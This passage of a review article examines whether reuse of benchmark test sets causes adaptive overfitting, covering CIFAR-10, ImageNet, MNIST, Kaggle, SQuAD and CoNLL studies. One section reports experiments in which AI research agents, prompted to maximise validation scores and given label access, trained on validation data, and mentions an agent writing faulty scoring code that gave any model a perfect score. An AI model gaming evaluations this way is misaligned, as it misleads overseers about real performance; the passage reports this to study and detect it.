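These changes in rank are much larger than those in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, partly because the leading entries have similar scores, so a small gain can move a method up many places. Part of the gain may also be real. The leaderboards split molecules by core structure, so the test molecules have different core structures from the training molecules. Choices made on the test data may therefore suit unfamiliar structures in general, not only the molecules in the test set. Koleiev and colleagues had no third set of molecules to check how much of the gain was real.

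Tuning on the test set also did not beat the strongest methods on every leaderboard. MapLight, which uses the same molecular descriptions for all 22 properties, ranked in the top three on 17 leaderboards, more often than the overfitted method did. Fitting to individual test sets does not easily explain this consistency.

### AI agents as researchers

Besides choosing from a list of settings, developers read the latest score, think of a change and write new code. Bertran and colleagues gave this work to AI agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus. The eight tasks included recognising images in CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, predicting income from census data, generating images and modelling language.

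On each task, an agent called the explorer spent up to several hundred rounds writing training code, submitting models and seeing their validation scores. It could not see the validation examples. The experimenters kept a separate holdout set, which no agent could use, to measure the models' true performance. They gave the explorer neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose among them by score. Validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks.

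Bertran and colleagues then tested whether short descriptions could explain this. Each time the explorer set a new record, a second agent summarised the strategy in at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third agent, the reproducer, received only the summary, the training data and basic starter code. One 63-token summary for CIFAR-10 contained the size of each network layer, the learning rate, a few other settings and an instruction not to alter the training images.

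With either length of summary, the reproducer's validation score came within 5% of the explorer's, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. On six of the tasks, reproducers that received a blank summary did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries carried useful information. In one language-modelling run, a strategy with about 30 unusual choices still worked after compression to 16 tokens. It failed at 8 tokens, when the summary no longer had room for the batch size and other important settings.

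This is good evidence that successful strategies can be described briefly to a reader who knows the field, but it provides only a weak guarantee. With 100,000 possible tokens, the bound for a 32-token summary and 5,000 validation examples is about 20 points. The bound also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's original.

In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This is a stricter version of the Ladder, which also reports a rounded score for each new best model. On all eight tasks, the explorer did at least as well on the holdout set as it did with full scores. The exact scores apparently didn't help, which fits the idea that researchers mostly build on clear improvements.

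One-bit feedback also gives a useful guarantee for the explorer's own models. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 submissions and seven records. The first submission always sets a record, so the number of possible histories up to the seventh record is the number of ways to place six more records among 49 submissions:

49! / (6! × 43!) ≈ 14 million

With 5,000 validation examples, the union bound over these histories gives a margin of 4.7 points. A sharper inequality for high accuracies reduces it to about 2.5 points for the final CIFAR-10 model, which scored 93.9%. Across the five classification tasks, the margins ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual differences between validation and holdout scores were at most 1.9 points.

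### Making the agents overfit

Bertran and colleagues also induced overfitting on purpose, to test whether the short summaries would expose it. They told the explorers that the sole objective was to maximise the validation score and that past agents had achieved very strong results. They also let the explorers see the validation examples and labels. On five tasks they shrank the validation set, to 200 photographs for CIFAR-10, and on two of these they added wrong labels.

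The explorers used this access to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score, in relative terms. The new instructions were only one of several changes, so the experiment does not show that telling an agent to maximise a score is enough to make it overfit. The overfitting was also cruder than what test set reuse normally produces, because the models were trained directly on the examples used to score them.

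The advantage disappeared when a reproducer tried to copy it. A model that has memorised the labels of 200 photographs scores well on them, but a summary of its strategy contains little information about individual labels, and the reproducer did not have the photographs. The reproducer could use only the parts of the strategy that worked on the training data, so its score followed the explorer's holdout score.

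Bertran and colleagues turned this into a detector. They gave the reproducer up to 128 tokens and flagged a record if the explorer's validation score was more than 5% better than the reproducer's.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Validation score more than 10% too good | 38 | 0 |
| Other records | 6 | 58 |

The detector caught every case of severe overfitting and raised a false alarm for 9% of the other records. This can happen when the summary leaves out an important detail. The thresholds are too coarse to detect ordinary test tuning. At an accuracy of 94%, a relative difference of 5% is 4.7 points, about 40 times the average gain that Fregonara and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10.

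A gap between validation and test results can have causes other than overfitting. Earlier studies of AI research agents found that the agents' test results got worse during long searches, and attributed this to overfitting. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the decline on 30 Kaggle contests by letting agents split the data and measure their own progress. Some agents got lucky splits, and at least one wrote faulty code that gave a perfect score to any model.

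The decline disappeared when the experimenters scored every model on the same hidden examples. Choosing the final model with data not used in the search made little difference, although it should have helped if the agents had overfitted to the search data. Choosing it by test score would have improved an agent's position by only about 4 percentile points. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that unreliable scoring caused the earlier decline, but warn that agents with more computing power may still overfit.

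### Longer searches and older methods

Thirty settings, or a few hundred rounds by an agent, are few compared with the work behind the more than 15,000 papers that report CIFAR-10 results. How much a longer search would add depends on whether later tries use earlier scores.

If each try is chosen without looking at earlier scores, the gain grows very slowly. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and changed only the random seed. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. To check whether those seeds were really better, Jordan divided the test set into two halves. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points. So a search 2,000 times as long as the one by Fregonara and colleagues gained a little over half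 a point by luck. Their random search is a similarly mild case, because they drew all 30 settings without looking at any scores.

Searches that learn from earlier scores are closer to real research. *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) compares several automatic ways of choosing algorithms and hyperparameters over 200 tries. On average, validation and test results improved together, with only small gaps between them. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), a large reanalysis of tuning experiments, finds that overfitting to the validation data is usually mild. But in about 10% of cases, the chosen setting did worse on new data than the default or the first setting tried, despite its better validation score.

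None of these searches was as large as a whole field's, and the experiments on CIFAR-10 could not have detected overfitting from earlier years. Fregonara and colleagues took their architectures from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard and made their new test sets from the original 60,000 photographs. Bertran and colleagues split the official test set into a validation half and a holdout half, and their agents presumably knew many published CIFAR-10 recipes. If researchers had already tuned those recipes to the official test photographs, the scores on both halves would be too high by about the same amount, so the difference between them would still be close to zero.

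The same design also hides dataset-specific choices, such as small filters for small photographs, because they help equally on both halves.

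## Old models scored on new test data for the same task

A new test set can reveal overfitting that splitting the old test set would not. If models have overfit to the old set, scores on the new set should drop more for newer models than for older ones, because each generation builds on more test scores than the last.

### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

Recht and colleagues made new test sets for both benchmarks by repeating the original collection as closely as they could. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018), their first paper on CIFAR-10, describes the steps. CIFAR-10's makers took their photographs from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 nouns. Recht's team traced every CIFAR-10 photograph back to its noun, because some classes have an unusual mix of nouns.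 For example, the most common noun in the airplane class is "stealth bomber".

One author, acting as the students who had labelled CIFAR-10, then chose about 9,000 candidates for the same nouns from the unused pictures. Another, acting as the researchers who had checked the students' work, removed unclear pictures. They sampled about 2,000 of the rest in the original proportions, leaving out near-duplicates of CIFAR-10 pictures. Nobody ran a model on the new pictures until the set was complete.

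For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to the image-sharing site Flickr in roughly the same years as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at grids of 48 photographs and clicked those that showed a given class. A photograph's selection frequency is the share of workers who clicked it. The grids included some original ImageNet photographs, so the team could measure their selection frequencies too. For each class, the team then sampled ten new photographs with the same spread of frequencies as the old ones, for a total of 10,000.

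Every model did worse on the new photographs than on the original test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop equaled about five years of progress. The models' ranking hardly changed.

| Benchmark | Model | Old test set | New test set | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
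| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

A different model ranks first on the new ImageNet test data, but PNASNet and NASNet have the same new score to one decimal place, so the change means little.

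Straight lines describe the results well:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

The 95% confidence intervals for the two slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19, so both are clearly above 1. Even small gains on the old photographs often carried over to the new ones. In the 2018 paper, Cutout, which blanks out part of each training picture, improved one strong network by only 0.12 points on the old CIFAR-10 test set but by about 1.5 points on the new one.

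### What a slope above 1 shows

If half of each improvement on CIFAR-10 had come from fitting the old test photographs, a two-point gain on the old test set would have brought only one point on the new one, and the line of new accuracy against old would have had a slope of 0.5. If overfitting had accounted for a growing share of later gains, the line would have flattened towards the top. Recht and colleagues found neither pattern, so growing adaptive overfitting cannot explain much of the progress on these benchmarks.

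A slope above 1 does not by itself mean that later models cope better with new photographs, because any harder test set tends to produce it. A model with 98% accuracy has few errors left to remove on the old photographs but more on the new ones. Recht and colleagues describe this with a simple model. Each photograph has a difficulty τ, each trained model *j* has a skill *s*ⱼ, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(*s*ⱼ − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

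*A*ⱼ = Φ( (*s*ⱼ − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts accuracy to a scale with no upper limit. If the new photographs are harder on average but no more varied in difficulty, every model's score on that scale drops by the same amount.

In the table, ResNet-110 fell from 93.5% to 85.2%, a loss of 0.47 on the converted scale. If the other CIFAR-10 models had lost the same amount on that scale, the best one would have scored 95.3% and random features 72.4%, close to their real scores of 95.5% and 73.1%. By this rough check, a uniformly harder test set accounts for almost the whole pattern on CIFAR-10, including the steep slope.

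The fit is a little worse on ImageNet. AlexNet's loss was 0.31, and the same loss would have given PNASNet a score of 73.7%, but it scored 72.2%. The 1.5-point shortfall could come from slightly more overfitting in PNASNet, or from the new photographs varying more in difficulty than the old ones. Sampling error also makes each model's new score uncertain by about a point.

Other forms of adaptive overfitting could be present without affecting the slope. If test set reuse had raised all the scores by about the same amount, the scores of old and new models would fall equally on the new test data. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and write that testing for it probably requires new examples from exactly the same population. Researchers may also have overfitted the later models slightly more while making them better at hard photographs, with the two effects cancelling out.

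With 2,000 photographs, each CIFAR-10 score is uncertain by about one point, so small effects would be hard to see. Deliberately tuning to the test set gained only 0.12 points in the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues.

### Why the new ImageNet photographs were harder

Recht and colleagues looked for other causes of the drop. On CIFAR-10, retuning the hyperparameters recovered only about 0.6 points. On ImageNet, accuracy depended heavily on how they picked photographs from the candidates. They built three test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs and removed mislabelled ones by hand.

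| Rule for choosing photographs | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same spread of frequencies as the old test set | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

When tested only on the photographs that workers had selected most often, models scored higher than on the old test set. This suggests that the drop came mainly from the distribution gap. However, the old photographs had an average selection frequency of 0.71, so by this measure the first new set should have been slightly easier. Accuracy on it still fell by almost 12 points.

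Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced the contradiction to noise in the selection frequencies. Only about ten workers had judged each new photograph, so some doubtful photographs got a high frequency by luck. A high frequency was more often due to luck for photographs from Flickr than for those from ImageNet, because the unfiltered Flickr pool contained many more doubtful photographs. ImageNet's makers had already removed most of theirs.

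An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 90% of workers would select a clear photograph and 60% would select a doubtful one. In the Flickr pool 70% of the photographs are doubtful, and in ImageNet 20% are. Consider a photograph that exactly 8 of 10 workers selected. The probability of this result is 0.194 for a clear photograph and 0.121 for a doubtful one. By Bayes' rule, a Flickr photograph with this result is doubtful with a probability of

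0.7 × 0.121 / (0.7 × 0.121 + 0.3 × 0.194) ≈ 59%

The same calculation gives about 14% for an ImageNet photograph. All of these photographs scored 8 out of 10, but if many more workers judged them, the Flickr photographs would average a frequency of about 72% and the ImageNet photographs about 86%.

The problem cannot be detected from the original votes. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping a pile of fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. Those coins look two-headed until they are flipped again. The team had 40 new workers judge each photograph. The average frequency was 85.2% for the old photographs and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new photographs were more doubtful. The team also rebuilt the new test set from the original votes, using five workers per photograph instead of ten. The extra noise increased the drop from 12 to 14 points, as expected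 under this explanation.

Engstrom and colleagues then estimated what the models would have scored if the new photographs had matched the old ones in true selection frequency. Weighting the new photographs by the 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Some noise remains even with 40 workers, and correcting for it reduced the drop further. The jackknife, a standard correction that estimates bias by leaving out one observation at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5.

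About 8 of the 11.7 points therefore came from an accident in how the photographs were selected. Adaptive overfitting could account for some or all of the remaining 3.6 points, but so could other differences between the photographs, and Engstrom and colleagues had no way to tell these causes apart.

### New examples from the same population

Separating the two requires unused test examples from the original population. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 1994, has such examples. Its makers prepared 60,000 test digits but distributed only 10,000, and the other 50,000 were lost. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed them from the source collection by working out how the makers had cropped, shrunk and centred each digit. They also reconstructed the 10,000 known test digits as a check. LeNet-5, an early neural network, had an error rate of 0.82% on the originals and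 0.81% on the reconstructions.

They then compared ten models, seven of which are in this table.

| Model | Error on the official 10,000 digits | Error on the recovered 50,000 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
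| Best entry from a public challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Every error rate rose, by 0.08 to 0.41 percentage points. This could be the uniform overfitting that the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results did not rule out. The nearest-neighbours method, which labels a digit by its closest matches in the training set and has only one main setting to tune, made 8% more errors in relative terms. The other nine models made 13% to 43% more, a difference in the direction one would expect if tuning had contributed to the rise.

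But the official test set may also have been slightly easy. Half of its digits came from only 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, whose writing was very clean, so it was not quite a random sample. Most of the increases are also close to the margin of error, which is 0.2 points for LeNet-5's official score. Whatever the cause, the effect is small after 25 years of use. Only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places in the ranking of ten, and the best model stayed first.

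Yadav and Bottou explain why model rankings stay reliable longer than scores. When two models are tested on the same digits, only the digits that one model gets wrong and the other gets right affect the comparison. Suppose that model A makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and model B makes 170, with 40 digits that only A gets wrong and 10 that only B gets wrong. If the two models were equally good, the standard deviation of the difference in errors would be about √(40 + 10) ≈ 7. The actual difference of 30 is more than four standard deviations, so it is unlikely to be luck.

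If the two models had been tested on separate sets of digits, the standard deviation would have been about √(200 + 170) ≈ 19, and the same difference could easily be due to chance. By the paper's calculation, the conclusion that B is better holds with 95% confidence even if it is one of 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, A's error rate of 2% is uncertain by half a percentage point, more than the difference between the models. The calculation does not cover methods designed with knowledge of earlier scores.

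### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests allow the same check on many more datasets. Entrants submit answers for all the test examples, but until the deadline they see only their score on the public part of the test set. Scores on the rest, the private part, decide the winner. If the organisers divided the examples at random, both parts come from the same population, and the difference between an entrant's two scores estimates the adaptivity gap directly.

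*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points. It was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance.

Five of the 34 contests had larger differences, and all five had flaws. In a contest on recognising floor surfaces from a robot's movements, the organisers had cut continuous recordings into pieces and had not divided the pieces at random. In another, on decoding brain activity, the division was also not random, and the test data came from only seven people. The other three contests each had between 300 and 500 test examples in total. Contests with other scoring rules had similar exceptions. For example, one organiser had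 apparently divided charity projects by date, and in a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the labelled test data on a public website. These contests show what can go wrong with a test set, but they don't show that it is dangerous to reuse a sound one.

The best entries are the most likely to be overfitted, so Roelofs and colleagues also looked at the top 10% by public score. In the insurer Allstate's contest, which had 24,532 submissions, the public scores of these entries were about one point too high. With as many submissions, the majority-vote attack would gain about 20 points on a two-class test set the size of the contest's public one. In a speech recognition contest with a similar number of submissions, the top entries' public scores were about a point too low.

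A finer test did find traces of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues calculated how often a random division of the test examples would produce a difference as large as the one observed. In the four largest contests, the differences were least likely to be due to chance among the top entries and most likely to be among the teams' first submissions. Large test sets make even tiny differences detectable, so the effect may be very small. They suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum to guard against adaptive overfitting.

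Using more recent data, *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, similarly finds that public and private scores generally move together, although both can vary considerably. But a contest typically lasts a few months, so we cannot tell from Kaggle what decades of reuse would do.

Leaderboard ranks are less stable than scores. Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank, because chance alone reorders entries that are nearly tied. Deliberately tuning a model to the public leaderboard can also lower a team's final rank. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on finding the Higgs boson in particle data. The team that led the public leaderboard had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it finished eighth.

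In a similar example from text search, *MS MARCO* (2021) reports that the best system on the benchmark's public leaderboard came third or fourth on average on new queries, depending on the measure. This may be chance, because there were only 45 new queries, compared with 5,793 public ones.

### Where text differs from images

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) is the closest counterpart to the ImageNet study for text. Miller, Krauth and colleagues retested more than 100 models from the leaderboard of SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark in which a model answers a question by selecting words from a Wikipedia passage. The F1 score measures how much the selected words overlap with a reference answer, from 0 to 100.

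The team took new passages from the 2016 versions of articles on the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers had used. Crowdworkers wrote questions and answers with nearly the same instructions and pay as for SQuAD. The team repeated the procedure with *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon product reviews. Members of the team also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

| Source of the passages | Average drop for models | Slope | Drop for people |
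|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 1.02 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 1.19 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 1.36 | 3.0 |

The drop on new Wikipedia passages is much smaller than the drops on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, perhaps because the team did not have to judge which photographs were clear enough to include. The slope also differs in that it is below 1, so the better models lost slightly more, as they would under mild adaptive overfitting. XLNet, the leading model, fell from 95.1 to 92.3, while a much weaker model fell only from 77.2 to 76.5.

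Human scores also fell, from 95.1 to 92.4, almost exactly as XLNet's did, even though people had not tuned themselves to the old test set. So the new questions were probably a little harder, or their reference answers less consistent, for anyone near the top of the scale. Miller and colleagues found no evidence of adaptive overfitting. SQuAD's official test set had also been better protected than ImageNet's, because its answers were secret and developers had to submit their models to get a score.

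The other three sources show a weakness that a Wikipedia test set would not have shown. Models lost 14 to 17 points on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, while people lost about 3. The models had learned to answer questions about Wikipedia articles better than questions about text in general, which can happen without adaptive overfitting.

Old scores still predicted new ones well, but less reliably for the leader, XLNet, which fell to fifth place on Amazon reviews and lost almost 10 points on the *New York Times*, where a large BERT model lost about 2. In *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Miller (2022) later compared more than 100,000 models across over 60 changes of data in vision and language, and in most cases again found a linear relation between old and new scores.

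The relation between old and new scores was much weaker when the new data came from a different time. CoNLL-2003 is a benchmark for named entity recognition, the task of marking the names of people, places and organisations in a text. Its test set contains Reuters news articles from December 1996. Liu and Ritter (2022) built a matching test set from Reuters articles of 5 to 7 December 2020 (*Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*). They trained more than 20 models on the original training set and scored them on both test sets.

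Changes in F1 ranged from a 20% relative loss to a 1% gain, and the slope was 2.73. Rankings changed far more than they did on images. Several models that had done very well on the old articles, including two named Flair and ELMo after the word representations they use, dropped seven places. One version of T5, a newer kind of language model, rose eleven. Newer methods had made more progress than scores on the old test set showed.

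Liu and Ritter attribute most of the difference to the age of the text the models had learned from before training on CoNLL-2003. Flair and ELMo had learned from news of about 2007 to 2011. When they retrained both models on news from 2016 to 2019, ELMo's score on the 2020 articles rose from 87.1 to 90.8, while its score on the 1996 articles fell from 92.4 to 92.1. Its relative loss shrank from 5.7% to 1.4%, and Flair's from 5.6% to 2.7%. Architecture and size also mattered, since the retrained models still lost more than the best newer ones.

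Liu and Ritter checked for adaptive overfitting by reshuffling the original articles into new training, development and test sets. Models overfitted to the old test articles should have scored lower on the new test set, but almost all the models scored higher. This is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment because there was only one reshuffled version, and Liu and Ritter note that its test set may have been unusually easy, which could hide a small amount of overfitting.

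### New labels for the old photographs

All these retests kept, or tried to keep, the original labelling rules, so they could not show whether models had learned the labellers' habits. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) therefore relabelled the old photographs instead of collecting new ones as Recht and colleagues had.

ImageNet's labellers saw one proposed label at a time and answered whether it applied. A worker might accept "quill" for a photograph of a feather boa because the better label was not shown. Beyer and colleagues had several models propose labels for each photograph, and kept the original label if all the models agreed with it. For each of the other 24,889 photographs, five people saw up to eight proposed labels at once and judged which ones applied.

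The team combined the answers using a statistical procedure that accounts for each person's reliability. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs, and the team discarded the 3,163 photographs that had no labels left. A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of a photograph's new labels.

Beyer and colleagues then split the models into two halves by their original ImageNet accuracy. In the weaker half, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on the new ones. In the stronger half, which contained the more recent models, the gain was only 0.51 points. Some decline is expected because a more generous scoring rule leaves strong models fewer errors to remove. The decline alone therefore does not prove that the later models had fitted the original labels.

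A second, more direct analysis uses photographs labelled "desktop computer". These usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, which are all ImageNet classes. If the original label were a random choice among the objects in the picture, a model could score at most about 30% on these photographs. Two strong recent models scored 71.1%, so they must have learned which object the labellers tended to name.

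The older network VGG-16 scored 60.0% on this class, but the newer models exceeded the limit on more classes. On photographs labelled "muzzle", for example, the limit was 73.8%, while VGG-16 scored 55.0% and the two newer models scored 90.0% and 100%. Across 253 ambiguous classes, the best recent models did better overall than a model could without having learned the labellers' habits. Part of this advantage may come from reasonably identifying the main subject of a photograph, as people do. But the advantage applies only to data labelled in the same way, and Beyer and colleagues conclude that it accounts for a significant fraction of the progress on ImageNet.

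Models can learn these habits from the training labels, without any reuse of the test set. The finding is compatible with the slope of 1.11 that Recht and colleagues measured, because their workers followed instructions close to the original ones and probably reproduced many of the same habits.

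## Old and new methods trained again on different datasets

Researchers have to train a method again on a new dataset to find out whether it also works on other kinds of data. They can only use a new test set to evaluate models that are already trained.

Accuracies on different tasks are not comparable, so these studies look at whether methods keep their order and their leads. Most start from ImageNet and train in one of two ways. Training from scratch starts with random weights, so only the network's design and perhaps its settings carry over from ImageNet. Fine-tuning takes a network already trained on ImageNet and continues training it on the new data. Practitioners with little data usually fine-tune, but the result then reflects both the architecture and what the network learned from ImageNet's photographs.

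### A large dataset built to differ from ImageNet

Would the same architectures have come out ahead if researchers had spent the 2010s competing on another dataset? To find out, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same scale as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, and made it as different as they could in other respects. They took the following steps:

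1. They listed the nouns that occur in the captions of LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the web.
2. They removed every noun that belongs to an ImageNet class, along with nouns that had too few images or were likely to bring up indecent ones.
3. They compared each caption with the dictionary definition of the noun, using RoBERTa, which has only ever processed text and so could not favour pictures that look like ImageNet's.
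4. They kept the 1,000 classes that matched their images best.

Nobody checked the images, so the labels are much noisier than ImageNet's. The classes are also less specialised than ImageNet's, which include 147 kinds of dog. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets an image came from was right 97% of the time.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known architectures from scratch, ranging from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). They already knew the ImageNet ranking, which might have led them to keep tuning any model that didn't match it, so they fixed the tuning rules beforehand. Each architecture started from its published ImageNet settings and had the same number of tuning runs. They could widen the range of settings only if a model failed to train, and then had to widen it for every model.

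The models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, from best to worst: EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Accuracies were far lower on ImageNot, at roughly 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the ratios between them were similar. EfficientNet V2 was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets. When Salaudeen and Hardt divided every accuracy by AlexNet's and plotted one dataset against the other, the fitted line had a slope of 1.01 and the correlation was 0.99. This slope is not comparable with the 1.11 from the replicated ImageNet test set, because the models on ImageNot were also trained on different data and for a different task.

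The result limits how much of the progress on ImageNet can come from its labellers' habits. Beyer and colleagues had found that strong recent models gained points by learning which object the labellers tended to name. Learning those habits doesn't help on ImageNot, yet the newer architectures kept their lead there. But web captions have their own regularities, and an architecture that learns one set of habits well may also learn another well.

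The identical ranking is limited evidence that the two datasets agree. AlexNet is so far behind that almost any large dataset would put it last. EfficientNet V2 and ConvNeXt are nearly tied on ImageNet, as are ResNet-152 and DenseNet-161, and chance could have reversed either pair. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images at random, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2 on both datasets. The published settings also came from years of work on ImageNet, so an architecture tuned especially well for ImageNet kept part of that advantage on the other dataset.

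### Images collected for practical purposes

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, found much less agreement. They chose six datasets of images collected to solve a particular problem, such as grading eye disease, rather than gathered from the web. On each dataset, they fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 56.5% to 83.4%. Every network had the same tuning budget of 60 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and training procedure.

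Over the whole range, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do better on the practical tasks, but most of the gain came at the lower end of the range. Among the 14 networks that scored above 70% on ImageNet, higher ImageNet scores went with little improvement on the practical tasks, as the slopes in this table show. A slope of 0.11 means that ten more points on ImageNet went with 1.1 more points on the practical task. Scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, though the measure differs for some tasks.

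| Task | AlexNet (2012) | VGG-16 (2014) | ConvNeXt-tiny (2022) | EfficientNet B4 (2019) | Slope above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ImageNet accuracy* | *56.5* | *73.4* | *82.5* | *83.4* | |
| Animals in camera traps | 63.6 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 73.5 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease in diabetics | 88.4 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 0.01 |
| Proteins under the microscope | 38.5 | 67.9 | 69.9 | 69.5 | 0.29 |
| Skin cancer | 92.8 | 95.3 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 0.05 |
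| Cassava leaf disease | 82.6 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 88.4 | 0.02 |
| Land use from satellites | 97.9 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 98.7 | 0.00 |

EfficientNet B4 scores ten points higher than VGG-16 on ImageNet, yet it did worse on four of the six tasks. The best of all 19 networks on cassava leaves was VGG-13, another design from 2014. The slope was steepest for proteins, largely because three vision transformers did badly on that task. Without them, the published scores give a slope of about 0.12. The best network for proteins was DenseNet-121, from 2016.

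Flat slopes could simply mean that networks already score about as high as a task allows. Any decent network gets 99% on handwritten digits, for example, so a better one can't score much higher. Fang and colleagues anticipated this and took four of their datasets from popular Kaggle contests, where hundreds of teams had already tried to get the highest possible score. If the best contest entries did clearly better than the fine-tuned networks, the task still had room for improvement.

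In the contest on eye disease, entrants graded each image from 0 to 4, and the score measured agreement with the doctors' grades, with 1 as perfect agreement. The winning team scored 0.936 on the hidden images by combining several networks, one of which, an Inception-ResNet v2, scored 0.927 alone. Fang and colleagues trained the same architecture with additional images and stronger image distortions, and their submission scored 0.896. Their ResNet-50 also scored 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890, while the networks from their main experiment scored at least 0.03 lower. The task therefore left considerable room for improvement, and changes to the training and data raised scores where better ImageNet architectures did not.

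The results of the cassava contest were similar. Its winner reported 89.5% for an EfficientNet, 89.4% for a small MobileNet and 88.8% for a vision transformer, while a combination of them reached 91.3%. On the satellite images, however, most of the networks scored above 99%, so the flat slope there is weak evidence. For skin cancer, Fang and colleagues measured the chance that a network gives a malignant lesion a higher score than a harmless one. They found a closer match with the ImageNet order when they used plain accuracy instead.

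Noise is another possible reason for flat slopes, since the test split for eye disease had only 732 images. But networks that scored well on one practical dataset tended to score well on the others. The networks' scores on camera traps had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their average scores on the other five datasets, compared with 0.58 for ImageNet accuracy. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.) For cassava leaves, the the correlations were 0.89 and 0.52. Some networks are better at such tasks, and ImageNet accuracy only partly predicts which ones.

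### Twelve web datasets and 500 random networks

Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested 16 networks on 12 datasets of food, birds, cars, textures and other subjects. They converted accuracies to log-odds, so that a step from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%, and averaged each network's results over the 12 datasets. The correlation between these averages and ImageNet accuracy was 0.96 when they fine-tuned the networks, but only 0.55 when they trained the same architectures from scratch.

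The lower figure covers both small and large datasets, which gave different results. For models trained from scratch, the correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, but 0.86 on the five larger ones. Kornblith and colleagues concluded that, in a broad sense, researchers had not overfitted to ImageNet.

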